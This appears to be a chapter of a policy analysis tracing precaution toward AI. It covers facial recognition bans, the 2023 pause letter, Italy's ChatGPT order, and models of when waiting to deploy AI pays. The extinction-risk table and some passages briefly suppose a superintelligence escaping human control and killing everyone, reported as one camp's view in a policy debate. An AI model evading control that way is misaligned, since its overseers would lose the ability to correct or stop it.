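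### The think-tank case against precaution

Ten days before OpenAI announced GPT-2, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published a long argument against this kind of caution. In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin defended the innovation principle, arguing that most inventions bring benefits and pose modest, reversible risks. They criticised eleven policies, some only proposed, including bans on police face recognition, a national board to license major algorithms, and rules that AI must be able to explain its decisions.

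It gives concrete examples of the drawbacks. Because of biometric data laws in Illinois and Texas, Google did not offer an app there that matched users' faces to famous paintings. Deep Patient, a hospital system trained on the records of 700,000 people, predicted diseases such as schizophrenia very well. Its developers could not say how it reached a given prediction, so a strict rule requiring explanations would exclude it.

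ITIF also argues that AI should not have to meet a higher standard than people. The campaign group Access Now had calculated that face recognition at US entry points would misidentify 76,000 travellers a year even if it were 99.9% accurate. ITIF replied that border officers make mistakes too, so the useful comparison is between errors with the software and errors without it. This is a good reply, but someone has to measure both and check whether the software's errors fall mainly on one group.

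The report is less convincing when it treats every restriction as a precaution. A New York taxi association, for example, wanted a 50-year ban on driverless cars mainly to protect its members' jobs. The promised benefits are also often forecasts, such as a $7 trillion "passenger economy" by 2050, an estimate partly from the chipmaker Intel.

ITIF accepts precaution for nuclear power because a mistake could be catastrophic. It therefore disagrees with people who fear superintelligence about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, but it offers little evidence on that question. It calls Musk's warnings "nonsense" and quotes a robotics executive who compared building a murderous AI to accidentally building the space station from Lego.

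Instead of bans, ITIF proposes holding whoever uses an algorithm responsible for the results, with penalties that rise with the harm and the negligence. Police would test face recognition for racial and gender bias and act only on high-confidence matches. That approach depends on people knowing when police use the software. New Orleans police admitted in 2020 that they had hidden their use of it from the city council for years, according to the privacy group EPIC (2022).

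### Cities ban face recognition

Police use face recognition to compare a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known faces. By 2019, good evidence showed that such software worked less well for some groups. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The same year, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's program, Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. The ACLU had used the program's default confidence setting of 80%, while Amazon recommends 99% for police work.

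ITIF pointed to tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, in which the share of failed searches fell from 4% in 2014 to 0.2% in 2018. These results are compatible with the critics' evidence, because the average error rate can be low while the rate for one group is high, and because missing the right person is a different error from identifying an innocent person. In December 2019 NIST reported that many programs made false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and Black faces as for white ones.

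San Francisco became the first US city to ban facial recognition on 14 May 2019, by a vote of 8 to 1 (Associated Press, *San Francisco bans use of facial recognition technology by police*, 2019). The ban covered the police and other city departments but not businesses, private individuals or federal agencies. It was part of a wider law that required departments to get approval for any surveillance technology. Somerville in Massachusetts and Oakland in California followed within months. Boston banned city use in June 2020, and Portland, Oregon, later extended its ban to private businesses. Dave counted about two dozen state and local laws passed between 2019 and 2021 to restrict facial recognition (*U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises*, 2022).

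### Companies stop selling to the police

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, by kneeling on his neck, and protests spread across the United States. IBM left the face-recognition business two weeks later. On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its face-recognition software, Rekognition, saying it hoped Congress would use the year to pass rules. The next day Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that his company did not sell the technology to police and would not until there was a national law governing it.

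The evidence on accuracy had not changed in those two weeks, but selling surveillance tools to the police had become embarrassing. Amazon did not explain the timing (Pisani, 2020, *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*). Campaigners called the pause a "public relations stunt" (Thorbecke, 2020, *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*). Congress passed no law, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely (ACLU, 2021).

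After the withdrawals, police could still buy from other suppliers. Unlike Amazon, specialist firms such as Clearview AI, which matches faces to photographs from social media, depended on police customers. A company can also restrict itself without a national crisis. *Responsible Facial Recognition and Beyond* (2019) describes how Axon, a large maker of police body cameras, decided in 2019 to keep face recognition off its cameras after its ethics board advised against it.

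### Which bans lasted

Several of the best-known restrictions weakened within a few years.

| Place | Original restriction | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont | Near-total ban on police use | Exception for child sex crimes, 2021 |
| Virginia | Ban on local police use, 2021 | Replaced by rules on accuracy and use, July 2022 |
| New Orleans | Ban on police use, 2020 | Council allowed it again for criminal investigations, July 2022 |
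| California | No face recognition on police body cameras, 2019 | Lapsed at the start of 2023 |
| San Francisco | Ban on city use, 2019 | Still in force, but a 2024 ballot measure opened a possible loophole for police cameras |

Bans in Boston, Oakland, Portland and more than a dozen other places still appear on EFF's list, although the list also includes New Orleans.

Crime was the main argument for relaxing the bans. Reported homicides in New Orleans had risen 67% in two years, and the police chief wanted every available tool. Higher crime increases the harm that going without the software could do, but it isn't evidence that the software is accurate. The suppliers had also organised. Dave reports that they had little say when Virginia passed its ban, but their lobbyists were prepared the next year.

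The new Virginia law resembles what ITIF had recommended. Police may use only facial recognition programs that score at least 98% in a NIST test with little variation between demographic groups, and a match alone cannot justify a warrant. The law was partly a measured response to better technology, but government tests published in spring 2022 gave conflicting results. The Department of Homeland Security found little difference in accuracy by skin tone, while the agency that oversees federal contractors found that major programs failed disproportionately often on African Americans.

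Bans that survived were often easy to get around. Boston police could still receive facial recognition matches from other agencies, according to The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021). San Francisco police had outside police forces try at least five searches for them, according to a Washington Post investigation described in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*.

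### Did a victim, a substitute and a local council make the difference?

One explanation for these bans is that people could point to a nearby victim, the police had a cheap substitute, and a local council could decide alone. Advanced AI in 2015 had no victims, no obvious substitute and no single authority in charge of it.

The evidence that a nearby victim leads to restrictions is weaker than it looks. *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019) traces the city's change of policy to the false arrest of a resident, Denise Green. But a licence-plate reader had misled the officers who stopped her at gunpoint, and Floyd's death did not involve face recognition either. Both cases made people distrust the police, which was enough to turn them against a police technology. The later reversals happened even though false matches had produced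 actual victims. Where the people under surveillance cannot vote out the officials responsible, as in China's Xinjiang region, even a very large number of victims has not led to a ban.

A better explanation is that restrictions passed and lasted more easily when they required people to give up little. San Francisco's police had stopped testing face recognition in 2017, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco*, so the city banned something it was not using. In New Orleans, where the police did use the technology and wanted it back, the ban lasted less than two years. GPT-2 also fits, because OpenAI had no paying customers to disappoint. But a ban can stall even when there is little to give up. Maui Now's *Maui Council panel advances license plate reader bill* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a council committee on Maui,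 in Hawaii, put off a bill on face recognition, although the island's police do not yet use it.

It also helped that whoever imposed the restriction already controlled the technology's use. A city council can give orders to its own police, and OpenAI could decide what to do with its own model. States could also impose restrictions, as Virginia and Vermont did with statewide bans. Congress could restrict federal agencies and make grants to states conditional on similar bans, but it has not done so. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) reports that supporters of a national moratorium reintroduced their bill on 25 September 2026, after the ACLU had filed two more lawsuits over wrongful arrests that year.

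## The pause letter and the first government responses, 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, which in 2015 had asked only for research, called for a pause in training more powerful models.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 28 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, under which systems would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Existing products could stay on the market and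 other AI research could continue.

The signatories asked for a pause of only six months, but they set a strict standard for development afterward. They wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. This standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, as strong versions of the precautionary principle do.

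The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May and eventually more than 30,000. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Elon Musk; and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A few researchers at DeepMind signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Pranksters added the names of some people who had never agreed to sign, so the institute had to tighten its checks.

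### What the companies did

No leading company announced a pause, and Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) likened the supposed pause to "a firing gun". Six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that the work was "still charging ahead". By then Musk had started his own AI company, and Amazon had announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

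The letter did get part of what it literally asked for. Sam Altman told senators in May that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*, points out that GPT-5 was essentially the only thing he and the other signatories had proposed pausing. He guesses that early tests had disappointed OpenAI and that it did not want to spend perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars on training until it had better ideas. But the delay did not produce the shared, audited safety rules that were the purpose of the pause.

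Max Tegmark, president of the institute that organised the letter, told Reed Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. His main aim was to let people ask whether to slow down without being dismissed as "Luddite scaremongers".

### The case against the letter

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who wanted more regulation of AI. The first work the institute cited as evidence of risk was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected within three days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that "powerful digital minds" were imaginary and distracted people from existing harms: companies exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media spreading, and power concentrating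 in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar case in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They matched each future danger in the letter with a present one. In response to the fear of a flood of machine-made propaganda, they cited the technology site CNET, which had already used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and then found errors in 41 of them. They answered the fear that all jobs would be automated with the case of workers who earned less than $2 an hour filtering toxic text for ChatGPT. A pause on new models would fix neither problem, because both came from models already in use. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that exaggerating what AI could do helped the companies selling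 it.

The Future of Life Institute replied in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that people could work on both current and future harms, and that it had supported the EU's AI Act and other measures against current ones. Bengio, in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, agreed that harm to people alive today was more tangible than distant risks. He wanted governments to weigh every risk by its size and probability.

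The evidence from 2023 is mixed on whether attention to one danger takes attention from the other. Axios found that by September people were talking intensely about the social, political and economic risks of the new chatbots, as the critics had wanted. But the British government was preparing a summit "aimed specifically at frontier AI".

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. Language models cost far less to build than nuclear weapons, and many people already knew how to build them. A compressed version of Meta's LLaMA model, in the same class as OpenAI's earlier GPT-3, could run on a 2020 laptop. The institute's staff answered that they wanted to stop only the largest training runs, which governments could define by the amount of computation. Tegmark told Albergotti that the chip farms needed for such runs were visible from space, and that the few companies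 making the chips could check who was buying them. He conceded that this would get harder, because better software would eventually do the same work with much less hardware.

Some also worried that a pause would help whoever ignored it. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to stop would solve anything. The institute's staff replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and Tegmark called the fear of China "overhyped" and a favourite argument of technology lobbyists. He thought the Chinese Communist Party had its own reasons to stop a company from building something the party could not control. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, told Axios that China's approval process for chatbots proved that governments could slow releases if they wanted to.

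The reply about catching up may not hold for a pause long enough to write the rules the institute's staff wanted. They admitted that writing them would take more than six months, and a rival might catch up in that time. Defenders of a longer halt therefore need a different argument. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) offers one, using game theory to argue that if states fear losing control of superintelligence enough, each may gain by stopping.

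Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, thought the episode was a "technopanic". He argued on the Technology Liberation Front blog that civil rights law, consumer protection and product recalls already applied to AI, and that officials could write new rules for "actual, rather than anticipated, problems". He also quoted the editors of Bloomberg Opinion, who saw little harm in a brief pause but expected it to grow into general opposition to progress. They called the demand for confidence that AI's effects would be positive "a formula for outright stagnation", since nobody can be fully confident about any technology in advance. The AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun wanted to regulate particular applications without halting the underlying research.

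Bengio answered that societies already accept somewhat slower progress in exchange for safer drugs, aircraft and cars. Tegmark wanted an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines. These comparisons are reasonable, but they describe a permanent system of approval, so the Bloomberg editors were right that the demands would not end after six months. The letter's examples of technologies that society had paused include human cloning and eugenics, which hardly anyone wants to resume. In October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Even that would still allow most AI research, so the prediction of outright stagnation was much weaker than the prediction that the demands would grow.

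### Italy stops ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, two days after the letter appeared, the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an urgent order under existing law that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

The order concerned privacy, not loss of control of AI. According to Security Affairs' *Italy’s Data Protection Authority temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns*, the Garante objected that OpenAI collected people's data without telling them and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. A data breach had also exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision in the same case, lists two more grounds: some of the information ChatGPT gave out was false, which made the personal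 data inaccurate, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although it offered the service only to people over 13.

On 12 April the regulator published its terms in Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023):

- **By 30 April**, OpenAI had to show people a clear privacy notice before they signed up and ask their age. It had to let anyone correct or erase false information about themselves, and object to the use of their data in training. It also had to justify that use by consent or "legitimate interest" and stop relying on its contract with users.
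- **By 15 May**, it had to run an information campaign on radio, television, the internet and in newspapers.
- **By 31 May**, it had to submit a plan for verifying ages. The system had to be working by 30 September and keep out children under 13, as well as teenagers without a parent's consent.

The Garante lifted its ban on ChatGPT on 28 April. By then, OpenAI had expanded its privacy policy, let people read it before registering, and created an online opt-out form, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. OpenAI made many of these changes across Europe, and ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that some of the new information also went to people outside Europe.

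This was a real pause, with conditions for resuming, but it was closer to a measured response than a precautionary one because the regulator was acting on alleged breaches of existing law. It also did not restrict the training of new models. Cross-Border Data Forum considers its immediate effect considerable, since within weeks OpenAI had changed a product that hundreds of millions of people used. The slower legal process achieved less. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026) reports that the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 and that a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026, almost entirely on a procedural point.

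The Garante succeeded because it could immediately close the Italian market to OpenAI and then list steps the company could complete within a month. Nobody could have written a similar list of steps for proving that GPT-4's successor would be safe.

### From alarm to pledges and reports

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and take licences away from companies that broke its safety standards. Marcus, who testified beside him, also wanted licensing. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses and no new agency. Licensing would have gone much further than anything the federal government did that year. It would also have suited companies that could afford the paperwork, and critics suspected an attempt at regulatory capture. A week later Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe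 if it could not comply with the AI Act, and then withdrew the threat. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a licensing system in September, but Congress did not pass it.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its hundreds of signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of the three had signed the pause letter, but they could endorse the statement without changing their plans because it proposed no specific action.

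That made the motives of the company heads easy to question. Dylan Baker of DAIR, the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued that the greatest risks from technology have historically come from the people who control it. But self-interest can't explain all the signatures. More than 100 professors of AI signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers.

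In July the White House obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test models internally and externally before release, protect them from theft, and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others already released. The pause campaigners had proposed almost the same threshold in March, but they wanted companies to stop there, while the commitments let companies continue if they tested their models. Aguirre told Axios that the commitments were "not nearly up to the task". Marcus noted that companies could still do as they pleased, and that although all of them had promised transparency, none would reveal what was in its training data.

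President Biden's executive order of 30 October went a little further by putting a legal duty on developers. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about the training, the security measures around the model and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The general threshold was several times higher than outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4, so it was aimed at future models. The order used computation to decide which training runs developers had to report, a measure the institute's staff had suggested in March for deciding which runs to stop. The order did not let officials block a model that did badly in safety tests, and President Trump repealed it in January 2025.

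Two days after the order, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British government's summit on AI safety. The governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", promised to study the risks together, and agreed to meet again. They set no limits on development. On the summit's second day, a smaller group, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release. Britain and the United States each announced a public institute to do such work.

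Before the summit, Aguirre had called the British process the best hope for "slowing down" AI. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, aimed only to "take a step forward" and "create an institutional framework", and by that standard the summit succeeded. The United States and China also both signed a text about the dangers of AI, which was unusual even though it bound neither of them.

### Why officials preferred reports to a pause

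DW reports that in March, the day after the letter appeared, the British government published a paper on AI that promised to "avoid heavy-handed legislation". That was one stated reason for restraint. Officials said less about why they did not want a pause in particular, so the other reasons given here are inferences from what they knew and what powers they had.

Governments had few people who understood frontier models, since most of the experts worked for the companies building them. To enforce a pause, officials would have had to judge which planned models would be "more powerful than GPT-4", and the institute's staff could offer only the amount of computation as a rough guide. Officials could require reports and tests without knowing as much at first, and they would learn more about the models from the results.

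American law also made a pause difficult, because no statute allowed the president to halt the training of an AI model. Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. The Garante had acted within days because European data protection law already let it stop a company from processing personal data. A US moratorium would have needed an act of Congress, and by late 2023 Congress had not passed even the milder AI bills before it.

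Officials also depended on the companies for what an outside tester needs: the unreleased model, the staff who know how it works, and some idea of when the next one is coming. Companies were willing to provide these in return for being allowed to continue, and they might have offered much less to a government trying to shut them down. But a government that relies on this goodwill has a reason to avoid upsetting the companies it is supposed to check.

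Finally, reporting would cost little if the warnings proved false. A rule that costs a hundredth as much as a pause has to lower the chance of disaster by only a hundredth as much to be worth adopting. A minister who thought the warnings were probably wrong could therefore still support the rule, and could point to action already taken if they turned out to be right. But a report doesn't prevent an accident unless somebody acts on it. The main benefit of reporting in 2023 was that it could help a later government decide whether to do more.

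Polls in 2023 found majority support for a six-month pause, but Marcus thought a moratorium was out of the question because too many people stood to gain from AI. These included company founders, investors, highly paid engineers, and politicians hoping for donations from technology companies.

### Three stories about AI risk

The way people described the danger may also have led officials to consider fewer responses. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three texts from different camps in the debate. The texts were *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction; *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster AI development; and DAIR's research philosophy, which concentrates on present injustice. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked what future each text describes, who wins and loses,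 what role it gives to technology, and how much people can still change.

They found that the camps share a way of arguing. Each describes a future that is almost certain to arrive unless people adopt that camp's remedy:

| Camp | What will happen otherwise | The remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | Superintelligence escapes control and kills everyone | A worldwide "off switch" for its development |
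| Acceleration | Fear and regulation lead to stagnation | Free markets and faster building |
| Present harms | AI deepens existing inequality | Power for affected communities, including the power to refuse a system |

Anyone who accepts one of these stories completely will see little point in the other remedies. To someone who expects extinction, a rule about training data is trivial. Andreessen regards even cautious safety rules as an obstacle to growth, and DAIR thinks a pause on future models doesn't help the people AI is already harming. The dispute over the pause letter followed similar lines.

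Oldenburg and Papyshev see the influence of the extinction story in Biden's reporting threshold, which treats a model as more dangerous the more computation was used to train it. They object that the threshold neglects harm to workers and problems that arise after release. This criticism is fair for the threshold but less so for the executive order as a whole, in which Biden also instructed agencies to act on discrimination, privacy and employment.

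The study is better evidence of how the camps argue than of why governments acted as they did. It uses one text per camp, and the extinction text dates from 2025, after Biden's order had been revoked. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers. Officials in 2023 also chose a mixture that no camp had proposed.

They recommend a measured response, in which governments would keep public records of the harm that AI causes, give victims a way to complain and be compensated, and test policies on a small scale before extending them. They acknowledge the objection that a catastrophe might leave no second chance, but reply that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable. They leave open whether that will remain true of much more capable systems.

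The stories also hid some agreement between the signatories of the pause letter and the *Stochastic Parrots* authors. Both groups wanted ways to identify AI-generated media and wanted developers to answer for the harm their systems cause. By the end of 2023, Congress had not made either demand law.

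## When waiting pays: the arguments and models that followed the pause letter

The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted a six-month pause to learn more about powerful AI and write rules for it. Over the next three years, economists, philosophers and safety researchers tried to work out when such a pause does more good than harm. They reached different answers mainly because they made different assumptions about how people discover that a technology is dangerous and whether anyone can undo the damage.

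### Option value

The earlier break-even calculation for a pause left out option value, the benefit of being able to decide later with more information.

Suppose a new technology has a 0.9 probability of being safe, in which case it would bring a gain of 100, and a 0.1 probability of being disastrous, in which case it would cause a loss of 2,000. Launching it now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110, so the developer should not launch it now. But suppose the developer can wait one period and find out for certain whether the technology is safe. The developer then launches only if it is safe, and a gain that comes one period late counts for 0.9 of its value. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81.

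The result depends on two assumptions, that the harm is permanent and that the wait reveals the truth.

| Assumptions | Value of launching now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is permanent and the wait reveals the truth | −110 | 81 |
| People can reverse the harm at a loss of 50, and the wait reveals the truth | 85 | 81 |
| The harm is permanent and the wait teaches nothing | −110 | 0 |

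If a mistake causes a loss of only 50, the developer does better to launch right away and withdraw the technology if it turns out badly. If the developer would learn nothing by waiting, launching later is just as bad a bet as launching now, so waiting is worth no more than giving up.

Most safety tests give only partial information. A test might pass every safe technology but catch only half of the dangerous ones. Launching whatever passes would still be worth −9, so the developer should not launch even after a pass, and the test adds nothing. The test has to catch more than 55% of dangerous technologies to be useful, and at 80% it makes waiting worth 45. A pause spent on weak tests can therefore waste time even when the danger is real.

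Sometimes the only way to learn is to use the technology. A trial at 1% of full scale would lose 1.1 on average, far less than the 81 that the information is worth. This works for a product whose harm grows with the number of users, but not if a single copy could cause the whole disaster, as people who fear losing control of superintelligence expect.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman applied this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have harmful uses, and the more capable it is by then, the greater the damage. Some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even if pupils were clearly learning less. A sector should switch once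 the extra output from the new technology outweighs the expected loss from being stuck with it if it proves harmful.

People in this model learn simply by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman work through an example with a 20% chance that the technology is harmful. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is harmful falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best course is to adopt slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

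Counterintuitively, a better technology should spread more slowly, because the possible damage grows with its capabilities, while a short delay takes only a little from a very large future gain. This result holds only where the damage would exceed the benefits. Where the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

In this model, unregulated companies adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. For example, a social media platform may profit from disinformation that harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing AI use at different rates in different sectors or, where that is impractical, keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until people are fairly sure it is safe.

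The 40-year schedule depends heavily on guesses, so it is a weaker argument for delay than it seems when compared with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months. The 20%, for instance, is the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts, doubled to allow for lesser disasters. The model also assumes that people learn as much about AI by leaving it alone as by using it.

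Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, dropped that last assumption. In his two-period model, the more widely people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, would cause damage of 4 per period if harmful, and has a 35% chance of being harmful. Using it everywhere for one period loses 0.4 on average, but everyone then knows whether it is harmful and can stop using it if it is. If gains in the second period are counted at 0.9 of their value, that period adds 0.585 on average, for a net gain of 0.185. A planner who expects AI to do a little more harm than good should therefore still try it, as long as society can stop using it afterwards. At a 50% chance of harm, though, the first period would lose 1 on average and the second would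 add only 0.45, so it would be better not to adopt AI.

Gans compares how learning from use and learning in the laboratory each change the best rate of early adoption. An optimist here is someone who expects the benefits to exceed the damage.

| | Learning from use | Learning in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Society can reverse adoption | Adopt faster | No change |
| Society cannot reverse adoption | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists do not change |

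Gans argues that laboratory tests work well for medicines but less well when the outcome depends on how people react. A test might show that chatbots discourage students but miss the personal tutoring they could provide over the longer term.

His argument applies better to releasing AI products than to the letter, which he describes as a call to pause adoption although it concerned only the training of stronger models. Learning from use also cannot help if the harm is extinction, because no one would be left in the second period to apply what was learned.

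Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it down again. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society is, because it receives a larger share of the gains or suffers less of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best protection against the worst case. This limit caps how far the company may scale up in each period and changes as information comes in.

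The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself, given what it knows. If a company with a greater appetite for risk than society stays below the cap, it probably has a good reason, such as the chance that bad news is coming, and society benefits from its caution too. Among policies that protect equally well against the worst case, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. This gives a measured response a mathematical basis, but Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

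They also write that, with hindsight, the 2023 letter "seems premature". In their view, more powerful systems have not caused significant harm, and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. This is fair evidence that people learned from use, but weaker evidence that going ahead was right in 2023. In the worked example, a developer who launches at once avoids harm nine times out of ten, but the risk is still not worth taking.

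### What delay costs

Delay postpones economic growth. If AI raised annual growth by 1.8 percentage points, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's faster case, an economy would be nearly 20% larger after ten years than it would be without AI.

Waiting may also lead to deaths that superintelligence could have prevented. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI, argues against waiting too long. He points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 31 million in six months. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. The average person alive today would then have about 1,400 years left instead of 40, so launching at once would raise life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about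 97%.

The 97% limit depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom also counts a death during the delay as avoidable only because he expects the cures to come quickly, though he notes that new medicines usually need long trials. Few people would take a 97% risk of death for a small chance of a very long life, and several of his later models allow for this by giving less weight to years in the distant future.

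His models of timing are more useful than the choice between now and never. Safety research reduces the risk each year, while people go on dying at a rate of about 1 in 40. Waiting another year pays if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than those deaths cost, and a death costs the extra centuries only if the launch would have succeeded. His formula gives these results when the chance of catastrophe starts at 50%:

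| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Best length of wait |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

The best wait is longest when research reduces the risk at a moderate pace, because very slow research makes waiting pointless and very fast research requires only a short wait. If the risk starts at 5% and falls by 10% a year, it is best not to wait.

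Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is when developers can build superintelligence but haven't yet released it widely, because researchers can then test the actual system. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause would usually last months or a few years. By this reasoning, the 2023 letter came too early. An early pause could also make a later one harder, if people decide the first was pointless and refuse another.

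All of this counts only the interests of people alive today. Someone who also cares about future generations will put much more weight on avoiding extinction, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that on that view even very long delays could be worthwhile. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the acceleration he sees in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, one critic expected people to quote it as a vague argument for speed. Bostrom replied that he did not endorse its viewpoint all things considered, and was examining one part of a more complicated ethical question.

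Bostrom also lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, an exemption for national security might move the work into military laboratories, and a temporary halt might become permanent. Another item on the list is what researchers call an overhang. If training stops but companies keep making chips and improving algorithms, the first models after the pause could be far more capable than the last ones before it, and nobody would have had practice with models of intermediate capability.

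The jump in capability after a pause could be large. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. After two years at that rate, developers would need between a ninth and a 3,600th as much computation. Progress would probably be slower during a real pause, because researchers test new algorithms by training models. The objection applies mainly to pauses like the one proposed in the 2023 letter, which would let most other AI research continue. A pause that also covered chips and algorithms would leave less of an overhang, but it would give up more benefits and be much harder to enforce.

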